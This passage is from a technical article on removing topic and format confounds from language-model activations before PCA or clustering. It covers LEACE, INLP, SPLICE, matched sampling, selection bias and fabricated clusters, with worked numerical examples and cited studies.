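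Measuring leakage only with linear classifiers can also make erasure look more complete than it is. On the Swiss court cases, labelled LEACE reduced the AUROC of linear classifiers to 0.577, but a small neural network still reached 0.923. LEACE removes differences between the languages' means but leaves other differences that the network could use. The matched PCA deletion reduced the network's AUROC to 0.817 because it removed all variation along its components, including those other differences. But Recall@10 was only 0.882 after PCA deletion, compared with 0.969 after labelled LEACE. Labelled LEACE is therefore the better choice here for grouping documents by content, even though a neural network can still identify the language.

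Kiepura and colleagues studied only language and source as nuisances, and didn't examine cases where the nuisance correlates with the content. They also used document embeddings, and how well the removal worked depended on the embedding model, so it could easily differ between the layers of a generative model too.

### Keeping only the relevant features

Sparse autoencoders also allow the opposite strategy of keeping the variation of interest and discarding everything else. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to do this for documents, using features that each have a short verbal label. The analyst enters a key phrase, such as "writing style", and keeps only the features with similar labels. The method records whether each remaining feature is present in a text and ignores its strength. It then measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number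 of features they share by the number that occur in either. If one text has features A, B and C and another has B, C and D, they share two out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Spectral clustering then groups the texts by these pairwise similarities.

Recording only whether a feature is present, and not its strength, would by itself make topic and truth count equally if each property in the numerical model had one feature. But topic probably has more features than truth in most dictionaries, in which case it would still dominate, so the filtering remains necessary.

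The researchers tested the method on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. They conclude that filtering features can cluster texts by a chosen attribute. They found that clusters based on autoencoder features were about as accurate as those based on ordinary embeddings, though they acknowledge limits in how well the features represent similarity.

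This method needs no labels for individual texts, but the analyst has to name the target in words, so it can't discover a concept nobody has thought of. The feature labels also have to be accurate. A feature labelled "formal tone" might respond mainly to legal vocabulary, and keeping it would bring topic variance back into the analysis. An analyst who can name only the nuisance could instead discard the features whose labels mention it and cluster on the rest. This could reveal an unexpected concept, but it would miss any nuisance feature with a misleading label.

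## Matching topic and format across samples

Matched sampling controls which texts the model processes and does not modify the activations. Minimal pairs are the strictest version, but an analyst who cannot write them can still match whole groups of texts by topic and format.

### Fixing, balancing and reweighting

An analyst can hold topic constant by analysing only legal texts, or balance it by choosing texts so that legal ones make up the same proportion of the true set and the false set. Reweighting also balances topic, but it counts some texts more than others instead of discarding any.

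In the earlier example, topic is a confounder because the 500 true texts are 400 legal texts and 100 recipes, and the 500 false texts are 100 legal texts and 400 recipes. The analyst can balance them by keeping 100 texts from each combination of topic and truth and discarding the rest, which leaves 400 in total.

To reweight the texts, the analyst divides 1 by the share of texts on the same topic that have the same truth value. A true legal text gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a false legal text gets 1/0.2 = 5. Each combination of topic and truth value then counts as 500 texts. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) describes this method, called inverse probability weighting, and notes that analysts usually have to estimate the probabilities. Unequal weights make averages less precise, so the 1,000 weighted texts give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones, which is still more than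 the 400 left after discarding.

| Sample | Texts | Needs truth labels | Mean difference, true minus false | Variance along t | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | No | 2v + 3.6t | 9.25 | Topic, tilted towards truth |
| Balanced by discarding | 400 | Yes | 2v | 9.25 | Topic |
| Reweighted | 1,000, worth 640 | Yes | 2v | 9.25 | Topic |
| Legal texts only | 500 | No | 2v | 0.25 | Format |
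| Legal texts in prose only | 250 | No | 2v | 0.25 | Target concept |

Balancing and reweighting correct the mean difference by removing the correlation between topic and truth. But they leave the variance along t at 9.25, so PCA still returns topic, as it did in the original numerical model, which was already balanced. Only holding topic constant or analysing each topic separately removes this variance. Balancing is still useful before erasing topic, because erasure then removes none of the truth signal.

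Keeping the topic constant requires only topic labels, but balancing topics across true and false texts also requires knowing which texts are true, unless the analyst writes the texts for the analysis.

Balancing samples across groups removes nuisance variance from the group averages. If every group contains the same mix of topics, topic shifts all the averages equally, and centring removes the shift. The emotion study relied on this when it used the same 100 topics for every emotion. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also applies PCA to averages, in this case role vectors that represent a model playing different characters. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. However, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, and the paper suggests that the rest reflects content and syntax.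 PCA on the individual responses could therefore have returned quite different components.

### What fixing costs

Fixing the topic works only if nearly all the samples are actually on that topic. If a share p of the supposedly legal texts are really recipes, the variance along t is 36p(1 − p) + 0.25. This exceeds the variance of 1.25 along v once p passes about 3%, which is also the limit for label errors in residualising.

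A strict filter leaves few texts. With fifty topics and ten formats, a collection of 10,000 texts has an average of only 20 per combination, which is too few for PCA. For the numerical model with 1,000 coordinates, a standard result from random matrix theory gives a minimum of about 63 texts, even with topic and format fixed. Below this number, the first component has almost no relation to v. Its cosine similarity with v is about 0.6 with 250 texts and about 0.87 with 1,000. Real analyses may need fewer texts, because averaging over many tokens reduces the noise.

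Matching on length can also leave few examples. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares activations on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, with activations on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Token length alone predicted very well which set a prompt came from. Pairing prompts of nearly identical length left only 20 usable examples, and the researchers based their main results on an expanded dataset instead.

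Devbunova used a looser method, histogram matching, to align the lengths of her casual requests with those of her benchmark questions. In histogram matching, the analyst divides the range of lengths into bins and selects texts so that each group has the same proportion in each bin. Wider bins keep more texts but allow larger differences within each bin. Her usual classifier still followed the benchmark layout, so matching length did not control for layout.

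A result from one topic may also fail to hold for others, just as Marks and Tegmark's axis for affirmative statements didn't work for negated ones. An analyst can check for this by comparing PCA results from several topics. Suppose true and false legal texts differ along one direction, and true and false recipes differ along a perpendicular one. With format fixed, PCA on each topic separately would find that topic's direction, with a variance of 1.25. If the analyst instead subtracted the topic means and pooled the texts, both directions would have a variance of 0.75, and PCA could return any mixture of them.

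Sometimes each category being studied appears only in its own topic or format, so there are no matched samples to compare. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines classifiers meant to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and finds that input format alone can perfectly separate the three. It recommends new benchmarks in which all three types share the same layout, number of options and vocabulary. It suggests studying subtypes of reasoning within one dataset until those exist.

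### Thirty completions of one prompt

A language model can overcome the shortage of texts by writing as many as the analyst wants on one topic. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, used this approach to look for dimensions of writing style without labelled examples. They used 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a thunderstorm or announce a successful project launch, and analysed each one separately:

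1. They sampled 30 completions of the prompt at temperature 0.9, a setting that makes the model's choice of words fairly random.
2. They averaged the activations of each completion's tokens in the second-to-last layer. Leaving out the prompt also left out the first token of the input, with its potentially huge activation.
3. They ran PCA on the 30 averages and kept the first two components.
4. They added and subtracted each component while the model generated new text. A second model, Llama-3-8B, read the two extremes and gave the difference a one-word label, such as "formality".

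Eight people separately listed up to five style controls they would want for each prompt, which produced 245 distinct requests. A label counted as a match if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with a request's embedding. Precision, the share of labels that matched, averaged 72.8% for Qwen3.5-4B over nine runs with different random seeds. The two components recovered 43.6% of what people asked for. The most they could have recovered was 51.7%, because people usually asked for more than two controls.

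DeepSeek-7B-Chat reached only 35.3%, and its leading components mostly followed structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu call this "structural entanglement" and suggest that DeepSeek's training tied style to format. There is a simpler explanation based on the numerical model, where, once topic is fixed, format comes first whenever it varies more than the target, even if the two are perpendicular. If two structural properties of DeepSeek's completions varied more than style, style would first appear in the third component. Mallavarapu and Gu raise this possibility, but they examined only the first two components, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

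They also ran PCA on embeddings of the completions from a separate text encoder. These components mainly followed length and shared vocabulary. Their precision was 38.4%, compared with 72.8% for Qwen's activations, which is fairly good evidence that Qwen's activations separate style better than the encoder does. But components dominated by surface properties can still match more than a third of the time. Some of those matches may be legitimate, since a person who wants a "conciseness" control is asking about length. DeepSeek's activations did no better than the encoder.

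The absolute figures depend heavily on the threshold of 0.65. Mallavarapu and Gu chose it to allow for near-synonyms, giving the example of "sarcasm" and "snarkiness", whose similarity is about 0.68. In a check on a single seed, they varied the threshold:

| Similarity threshold | Labels matched, out of 40 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 80.0% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | 22 | 55.0% |
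| 0.85 | 14 | 35.0% |
| Exact match | 10 | 25.0% |

Precision falls steadily across the range of thresholds, with no plateau that would favour a particular value, and the researchers describe 0.65 as a mid-range setting rather than an optimal one. Eight people made an average of 3.9 requests each, so every label had about 31 chances to match. Scoring the labels from one prompt against the requests for another would have been a useful control, because if "formality" matches for almost any prompt, high precision is weak evidence of what PCA found for this one. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the percentages, because every model was scored with the same threshold and requests.

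The nine repetitions produced 360 components, and 82.5% of their labels reappeared among the first two components for the same prompt. This suggests the results are stable, but the test compared labels, not directions. A judge limited to one-word answers may use the same few words for quite different components. Measuring the cosine similarity between components from different seeds would have tested stability directly.

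Keeping the prompt constant also kept the broad topic constant, but Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control length, variety of vocabulary or formatting markers such as bullet points. An analyst could ask for prose of a set length in the prompt, discard completions that don't comply, and then check whether the same components appear.

### Matching texts that already exist

Generated text doesn't help someone studying court judgments or newspaper archives. Social scientists often want to compare two groups of such documents that differ in subject, so they have worked on ways to match them. *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) combines a topic model, which estimates how much of each document concerns each topic, with a score for how strongly a document's words predict which group it belongs to. Two documents match if they fall into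 the same range on every topic and on the score. By default, the topic ranges are below and above 10% of the document.

The score matters because documents on one topic can still differ in important words. In a study of Chinese censorship, two posts could both describe a public march, but one might call it a protest and the other a holiday parade. Roberts and colleagues tested the method on 3,201 articles about international relations, using simulated outcomes with a known effect of −0.2. They hid the confounder, whether an article used quantitative methods, from the matching procedure.

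| Method | Average error in the estimated effect | Articles kept |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | −0.113 | 3,201 |
| Topics only | −0.034 | 2,143 |
| Word score only | −0.032 | 2,693 |
| Both | −0.022 | 1,447 |

Using both removed about 80% of the error but discarded more than half of the articles. It also changed the makeup of the sample. When Roberts and colleagues applied the method to the real question of whether women's articles receive fewer citations, the women's articles they could match were on average three years older than the full set and more often had a tenured author. The censorship study began with 4,685 social media users, and its final sample of 879 posts had less about human rights lawyers and central politics.

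In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) used human judgements of match quality to compare more than 100 matching methods, and described a trade-off between the quality and number of matches. They also pointed out that one group may contain whole types of document that the other lacks, in which case conclusions apply only to the types found in both.

These methods match topic better than format. Two documents of very different lengths can match if they cover the same topics in the same proportions, so Roberts and colleagues advise adding length as a separate variable when it matters, and the same applies to punctuation and spacing. They also recommend reading matched pairs and checking similarity with a measure that the matching didn't use. For activations, the analyst should match on text properties that don't depend on the target, since matching on words that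 express the target would remove it.

An existing collection may also have a structure that can replace a topic model. In their study of author style, Wegmann and colleagues matched topic by taking comments by different authors from the same Reddit conversation or, more loosely, from the same forum. They then had each model choose between a sentence with the same style and one with the same content. The original model chose the sentence with the same style only 5% of the time. After one form of training, this rose to 24% with random comments, 32% with comments from the same forum and 42% with comments from the same conversation. Closer topic matching helped, but even the best model chose content more often than style.

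The matching was also one-sided. In the conversation version, comments by different authors always came from the same conversation, but comments by the same author did so only 27% of the time. A model could have learned that similar content means different authors, the reverse of the original confounder. Wegmann and colleagues argue that it didn't, because performance was about the same whether or not the test comments shared a conversation.

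Once topic had been reduced, the clusters of comments produced with the best model followed small formatting habits instead of topic. In one cluster, 97% of comments lacked a final punctuation mark, and in another, 90% used the curly apostrophe. These are properties of how people write, but an apostrophe's shape may depend more on someone's phone than on their style.

### When selection creates a correlation

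Even an unmatched collection has usually been selected in some way. Suppose a fact-checking site covers every legal text but only false recipes. Topic and truth are independent in the full population, but in the site's archive every recipe is false and half the legal texts are true. In the archive, the correlation between legal topic and truth is 0.5, and the difference between the means of true and false texts is 2v + 3t.

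*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are negatively correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated among applicants. Statisticians call the selection a collider because both abilities affect it. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that researchers often expect selection to distort averages but not associations.

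Selection on two properties doesn't always correlate them. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give the exact condition. Let X be 1 for legal texts and 0 for recipes, and let Y be 1 for true texts and 0 for false ones. Write the probability of selection as

log P(selected) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

Selection then multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ₃), so it creates no association when δ₃ is zero. δ₃ is zero when each property multiplies the chance of selection by a fixed factor, regardless of the other property.

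| How topic and falsehood affect selection | True legal | False legal | True recipe | False recipe | Resulting correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubles the chance | 40% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Each adds 20 percentage points | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Either is enough | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |

An analyst can cause the same problem while cleaning data. Keeping only texts that a model classifies confidently, or that several annotators agree on, is risky if both topic and truth affect confidence or agreement. Discarding texts to balance a sample is also a form of selection and can introduce its own biases.

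Reweighting can undo some of this if the analyst knows the probabilities of selection. Gkatzionis and colleagues caution that researchers often estimate these probabilities with a model that has no interactions, which won't correct the bias adequately. Reweighting can't help in the last row of the table, because the archive contains no true recipes to upweight.

Selection can also affect the model itself through its training data. In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about someone who was a teenager in 1953. The models gave female pronouns a higher probability for later years between 1801 and 2011, with correlations above 0.75, even though the year should be unrelated to the person's gender. McMilin's explanation is that women gained more access over time to the prominence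 that earns a Wikipedia biography, so gender and date are related among the people Wikipedia covers.

She found a similar pattern for the names of Reddit forums, but it was five to ten times weaker in BERT, whose training data was less likely to reflect Reddit. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways and some of the forum names aren't gender-neutral. If the explanation is right, balancing dates and genders in the analyst's own texts would not remove the association, because the model would still connect dates with genders when it computed the activations.

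## How preprocessing can remove the concept being sought

Removing nuisance variance can also remove the target concept. This can happen when the target correlates with the nuisance label, when the analyst deletes more directions than the nuisance occupies, or when the target is the largest source of variance.

### Loss from a correlated label

Suppose an analyst is studying refusal and treats topic as a nuisance. In the numerical model, let s now be +1 if the model refuses and −1 if it answers, and let a be +1 for requests about computer security and −1 for requests about cooking. There are 500 requests on each topic, and the model refuses 450 of the security requests and 50 of the cooking requests. s and a are equal for 90% of requests, so their correlation r is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

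Residualising subtracts the mean activation for each topic. The average of s is r for security requests and −r for cooking requests, so the topic mean is m + 3a t + r a v. Subtracting it leaves

2b f + (s − r a) v + noise

Since s and a each have variance 1, the variance of the remaining refusal score is

Var(s − r a) = 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r²

When r is 0.8, residualising leaves 1 − r² = 36% of the concept's variance. The covariance of s − r a with s is also 1 − r², so the remaining score correlates with refusal at √(1 − r²) = 0.6. With noise, the correlation is 0.46, down from 0.89 before residualising.

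The 900 requests that follow the usual pattern now lie at 0.2 or −0.2 along v, where noise easily hides the difference. The 100 exceptions lie at 1.8 or −1.8 and account for 90% of the remaining variance. Splitting the requests at zero identifies refusals with 69% accuracy, down from 98%. This is worse than guessing that the model refuses every security request, which would be 90% accurate.

The last column of the table uses the same random-matrix result as the earlier discussion of sample size. It assumes that there are 1,000 coordinates and that the analyst has also removed format.

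| Requests where topic and refusal agree | r | Concept variance left | Correlation with refusal, before noise | Correlation with refusal, with noise | Texts PCA needs to detect the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | About 63 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 | 0.75 | About 110 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.46 | About 480 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% | 0.44 | 0.29 | About 1,700 |

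LEACE doesn't avoid this loss. After any linear map, the contribution of topic and refusal to each coordinate has the form c₁s + c₂a. Its covariance with topic is c₁r + c₂, which is zero only if the contribution is a multiple of s − r a. In this example, LEACE and projecting out the mean difference both leave about 0.97(s − 0.8a). The share lost depends on the labels, not on how strongly the model represents the concept, as with centring in an unbalanced set of contrast pairs.

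### Why the data can't show what the shared part represents

We can write s as 0.8a + 0.6e, where e has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with topic. Then

3a t + s v = a(3t + 0.8v) + 0.6e v

On the left, topic moves the activation along t and refusal moves it along v. On the right, topic moves it along both t and v, and an unlabelled property e, perhaps unusual wording, accounts for the exceptions. Residualising deletes 64% of the variance due to refusal if the left side describes the model correctly, but only variance due to topic if the right side does. Both sides give the same activation for every request, so no method can determine which is correct using only the activations and topic labels.

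An analyst might try to recover the lost part by finding a direction in the residuals and then projecting the original activations onto it. In the numerical model, PCA on the residuals finds v once format has been removed, and the original activations' projections onto v correlate with refusal at 0.89. But if the description on the right side of the equation is correct, this projection puts topic back into the score, so the analyst has to know which description is correct before using this method.

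*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that when the underlying factors are correlated, every generative model that matches the true distribution of the data is entangled. Existing methods failed to separate correlated factors in experiments with 4,260 models, though a few labels were enough to realign the factors afterwards. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full supervision can't put correlated factors into statistically independent subspaces, and proposes conditional independence as the goal instead.

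Labels for the target do help. Regressing the activations on topic and refusal together recovers 3t and v, because the 100 exceptions show the effect of refusal when topic stays the same. This assumes that the two effects simply add. Refusal labels are easy to get by running the model, but truth labels are often not as easy to get.

The analyst can also collect new data in which the two properties vary separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the topic of a set of prompts but changed the reason a model would refuse them. The researchers computed a new direction from 32 rewritten prompts and used it to steer Gemma-2-9B-IT on 50 harmful requests. When the direction came from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's capabilities, refusals citing a lack of capability rose from 6 to 26. Topic therefore can't account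 for everything the original direction did.

Other rewrites of the safety prompts, such as making them underspecified, had no measurable effect. This may be because a model that recognises a harmful request gives a safety refusal however the request is phrased. Some combinations of topic and refusal may therefore be impossible to collect. The experiment also compared different kinds of refusal rather than refusals and answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the example above.

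### Experiments with correlated labels

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can completely remove a concept that a single projection would only partly remove, because it keeps removing directions that predict the nuisance. In the refusal example, projecting out the direction of a least-squares topic classifier leaves about 0.99s − 0.33a along the remaining direction. This still predicts topic with 82% accuracy, mostly because refusal predicts topic. The second classifier uses that direction, and projecting it out removes refusal completely.

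Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a nuisance classifier can use the target's features even when the nuisance's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They consider a classifier that maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If the target's features also help separate those examples, the classifier gives them some weight because doing so widens the margin. Projecting out the classifier's direction then damages the target.

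They tested INLP on four datasets while varying how often the nuisance and target labels agreed. For each dataset, they first trained a target classifier on texts that all had the same nuisance label, so using the nuisance could not improve its predictions. They then applied INLP without retraining the classifier. Successful removal would have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

| Dataset | Target | Nuisance removed | Target accuracy after INLP |
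|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | 50% at every level of agreement |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | Random guessing, except when the labels were uncorrelated |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, except when the labels were uncorrelated |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Below 60%, except when the labels were uncorrelated |

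The results on the real datasets are strong evidence that correlation causes damage, since the collapse didn't occur in the uncorrelated versions. In the synthetic dataset, accuracy fell to chance even without correlation, so INLP must also have removed too many directions there. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Some of the decline may have occurred because information moved to directions the fixed classifier didn't use.

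Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. With 80% agreement in the synthetic dataset, when target accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had for the original classifier. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a removal method doesn't make a clean classifier start using the nuisance feature.

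They didn't test LEACE, but *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) did, using online biographies. The target was whether the person was a professor, and the nuisance was gender. The two labels agreed 90% of the time, which again gives r = 0.8. LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the activations and the target label, and projecting out the mean difference left 0.1%.

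These percentages probably overstate the damage. In the refusal example, the covariance between the activation and refusal is 2.4t + v, so most of it comes from topic. LEACE leaves only about 2% of the covariance's squared length, even though 36% of the variance due to refusal survives.

LEACE also did negligible damage when Holstege and colleagues used the full dataset, with 28 professions and no artificial correlation. A retrained classifier identified the profession with 81.6% accuracy both before and after LEACE. The researchers suggest that gender and profession are less closely related in the full data. The result is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that erasing source or language usually improved clusters and retrieval.

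An analyst may not know which properties correlate with the nuisance. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar say in *MANCE* (2026) that this makes it hard to specify what an eraser should preserve. Their method restricts each edit to directions in which nearby natural activations vary, and they report that it preserves other concepts better. But in the numerical model, natural activations vary along v, so this restriction alone wouldn't protect refusal.

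### Removing too many directions

Preprocessing methods choose which directions to delete by their variance or by how well they predict a label, and the target concept may lie among these directions. Deleting 20 random directions out of 1,000 would do little harm, since a concept would lose only 2% of its squared length on average.

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) measures the effects of removing successive gender components from three sets of word embeddings. Direct bias, which measures how far words lie along a gender direction, almost disappeared after the first component was removed. Removing more components had little further effect on it but kept distorting the embeddings. A second measure, based on associations between groups of words, rose and fell irregularly, so an analyst who kept removing components until it reached zero could badly distort the embeddings.

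In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at layer 12 stripped the answer's format and made the model answer directly. Removing the top three made it discuss each answer option instead, so the second and third components affected more than layout. This is only one example, but it agrees with the lower cluster purity that Kiepura and colleagues found after a large deletion.

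### When the target varies most

If the target is the largest source of variance, deleting even one component can remove it. Mallavarapu and Gu found style dimensions in the first two components, so routinely deleting those components would have discarded them. Because the topic was already held constant, no further removal was needed.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, show that individual high-variance coordinates can also contain the target. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then classified examples using only the highest-variance coordinate, with a cutoff chosen on 500 training examples. They also tested every other coordinate separately. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks for four of the models.

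| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Most accurate single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |

On film reviews, GPT-2's highest-variance coordinate was 91.7% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the full model. BERT's was much less accurate than the full model, but other BERT coordinates worked well. Across most models and tasks, coordinates with more variance tended to be more accurate.

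Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, found that setting GPT-2's dominant coordinates to zero barely changed its predictions. They used the original model, whereas Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the tasks. The average variance of GPT-2's largest coordinate rose from 619 to 3,512 during that fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned model can put the target in a dominant coordinate, but weak evidence about concepts a model wasn't trained to report. All the models were also small.

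A dominant component can also be an artefact. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component explained 96.7% of the variance in GPT-2's activations for 128-token inputs, but only 3.9% when the first token was left out. In Pythia-160M, the same step reduced the figure only from 92.4% to 88.2%, so most of that component had another cause. An analyst should therefore read the texts that score highest and lowest on a component before deleting it.

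### Preserving covariance with a chosen label

Holstege and colleagues propose a remedy for correlated labels called SPLICE. It is LEACE with a second constraint on the linear map P:

Cov(Ph, a) = 0 and Cov(Ph, s) = Cov(h, s)

The second condition preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen target label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which calls the method SPLINCE, notes that preserving only the length of this covariance would be a weaker condition, because the direction could change.

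In one test, Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama 2 7B while keeping factual gender, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. They measured how much each kind of information multiplied the odds of the model writing "he" rather than "she". LEACE and SPLICE both reduced the factor for stereotypes from 3.6 to about 0.8. The factor for factual gender fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE.

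SPLICE therefore amplified the factual information beyond its original strength, and the numerical model shows why. Only s − 0.8a can remain after topic removal, and its covariance with refusal is 0.36. To restore the original covariance, SPLICE must multiply the remaining score by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. This also multiplies the noise, so the score's correlation with refusal stays at about 0.45, as after LEACE.

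Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either. SPLICE can still help when the later steps are fixed or depend on scale, as PCA does. In the refusal example, the variance along the preserved direction rises to about 33, so PCA ranks it ahead of format.

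SPLICE doesn't solve the problem for unsupervised analysis, because it needs labels for the target concept. An analyst with enough of those labels could train a classifier directly, and PCA after SPLICE may mainly recover the concept the analyst labeled. SPLICE is more useful for protecting a known concept while searching for others. It can also distort activations, and its performance on a pronoun task fell as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers.

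### Testing a pipeline with a planted concept

An analyst can estimate the loss without target labels by adding a known concept to the data and checking whether the pipeline finds it. The synthetic dataset of Kumar and colleagues is a precedent, since they controlled sentence length and how often it agreed with the target. For PCA on activations, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose a property that leaves the topic unchanged, such as past or present tense, and rewrite the texts so that it agrees with the nuisance label at a chosen rate. The target's correlation is usually unknown, so try several rates, such as 50%, 75% and 90%.
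2. Measure how far the property moves the activations. Repeat the test with weaker and stronger properties to cover the plausible strengths of the target.
3. Fit the whole pipeline again on the rewritten texts, once for each number of directions removed.
4. Apply the fitted transformation and the leading component to new texts in which the planted property is independent of the nuisance.
5. Record how much of the property's effect survives and how well the leading component predicts it.

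The table shows the result for a numerical model with topic, format and a planted concept of size 1 that agrees with topic in 90% of texts. The pipeline deletes leading principal components. The second column gives the squared change in a processed activation when the planted concept flips, as a share of the squared change before processing.

| Components deleted | Planted effect left | First remaining component | Correlation with planted concept, fitting texts | Correlation with planted concept, balanced texts |
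|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Topic, tilted towards the planted concept | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 93% | Format | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 93% | Planted concept, mixed with topic | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0% | Noise | 0 | 0 |

Without the balanced texts, the analyst would conclude that deleting no components works best. The correlation of 0.82 comes almost entirely from topic, and it disappears when topic no longer predicts the planted concept. Deleting two components gives the best result, and deleting a third removes the concept.

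Adding a vector directly to stored activations takes less work than rewriting texts, but a random vector makes the test too easy because it would hardly overlap with the leading components. The results of Rudman and colleagues suggest that real concepts may overlap with those components considerably. A direction estimated from minimal pairs for a known concept would be more realistic.

The test also needs a control for the size of the deletion. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LEACE with a random erasure that removes the same amount of the activations. Erasing negation from BERT reduced the distances between minimal pairs by 3% to 10% at the layers reported, while random erasure had almost no effect. Another of the paper's checks failed because the task was so easy that the model was already 96.3% accurate, which left no room to detect a drop. A planted concept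 that is too strong would hide losses in the same way.

If the pipeline loses planted concepts of plausible strength, failing to find the target is not evidence that the model lacks it. If the pipeline keeps them, a negative result is stronger evidence, but preprocessing could still have removed the target if it overlaps with topic or formatting more than the planted concepts do.

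## How preprocessing can create structure that was not there

Preprocessing can also create fabricated structure: clusters, directions or correlations that are absent from the model's own representation. This can be harder to notice than a lost concept, because an analysis usually finds nothing interesting when preprocessing has removed its target, whereas fabricated structure can be mistaken for a real finding.

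### Three groups where the model had two

In the refusal example, topic and refusal have a correlation of 0.8. Residualising on topic therefore subtracts 0.8 from every security request's position along v and adds 0.8 to every cooking request's position.

| Request | Share of requests | Position along v before | Position along v after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, refused | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cooking, answered | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |
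| Cooking, refused | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Security, answered | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |

Residualising reduces the variance due to refusal to 36% and also changes the shape of the data. Suppose that averaging over more tokens has reduced the noise along v to a standard deviation of 0.3. Residualising then merges the two large groups into one, with a small group of exceptions on either side. K-means with three clusters puts about 88% of the requests in the middle cluster and about 6% in each of the others. With the usual noise of 0.5, the exceptions are only bulges in the tails, and about three quarters of the requests in each outer cluster are ordinary ones that noise has pushed there.

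The small clusters contain cooking requests that the model refused and security requests that it answered. In the original activations, a refused cooking request has the same position along v as a refused security request. The small clusters are separate only because they are exceptions to the pattern that the regression used, in which the model usually answers cooking requests and refuses security requests. An analyst might wrongly conclude from them that the model has special representations for excessive caution and for lapses.

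Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that classifiers can exploit such leftovers. They point out that residualising a two-valued feature on a two-valued label produces four values, as in the table. In many of their experiments, they removed the same label they then tried to predict, so perfect removal would have left the classifier no information about it. With two features from a heart disease dataset, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.74 before removal to 0.99 afterwards. The tree also shrank from 117 nodes to 5, because tiny differences between the new values were enough to identify the label.

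Activations rarely take only two values, but an analyst creates two-valued features by recording only whether each sparse autoencoder feature is present. Continuous features can leak too if their distributions are skewed. Hamdan and colleagues generated 100 random skewed features unrelated to the target. After they regressed the target out of these features, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) could explain 23% of the target's variance. Normally distributed features had no such effect. Linear classifiers also showed no leakage in these experiments, which fits the theorem that they cannot tell apart groups with equal means. That theorem does not rule out leakage when an analyst uses three or more clusters.

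The same thing happened with real confounds. Hamdan and colleagues tried to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings of 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression scores raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. This gain could have been legitimate, because removing a confound can reveal a signal that it had masked. To test this, they shuffled each speech feature across people, which destroyed any real relation to the diagnosis, and then regressed out depression alone. The AUROC was still 0.84, which is strong evidence that the regression had put information about depression into the features.

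### Fitting and testing on the same texts

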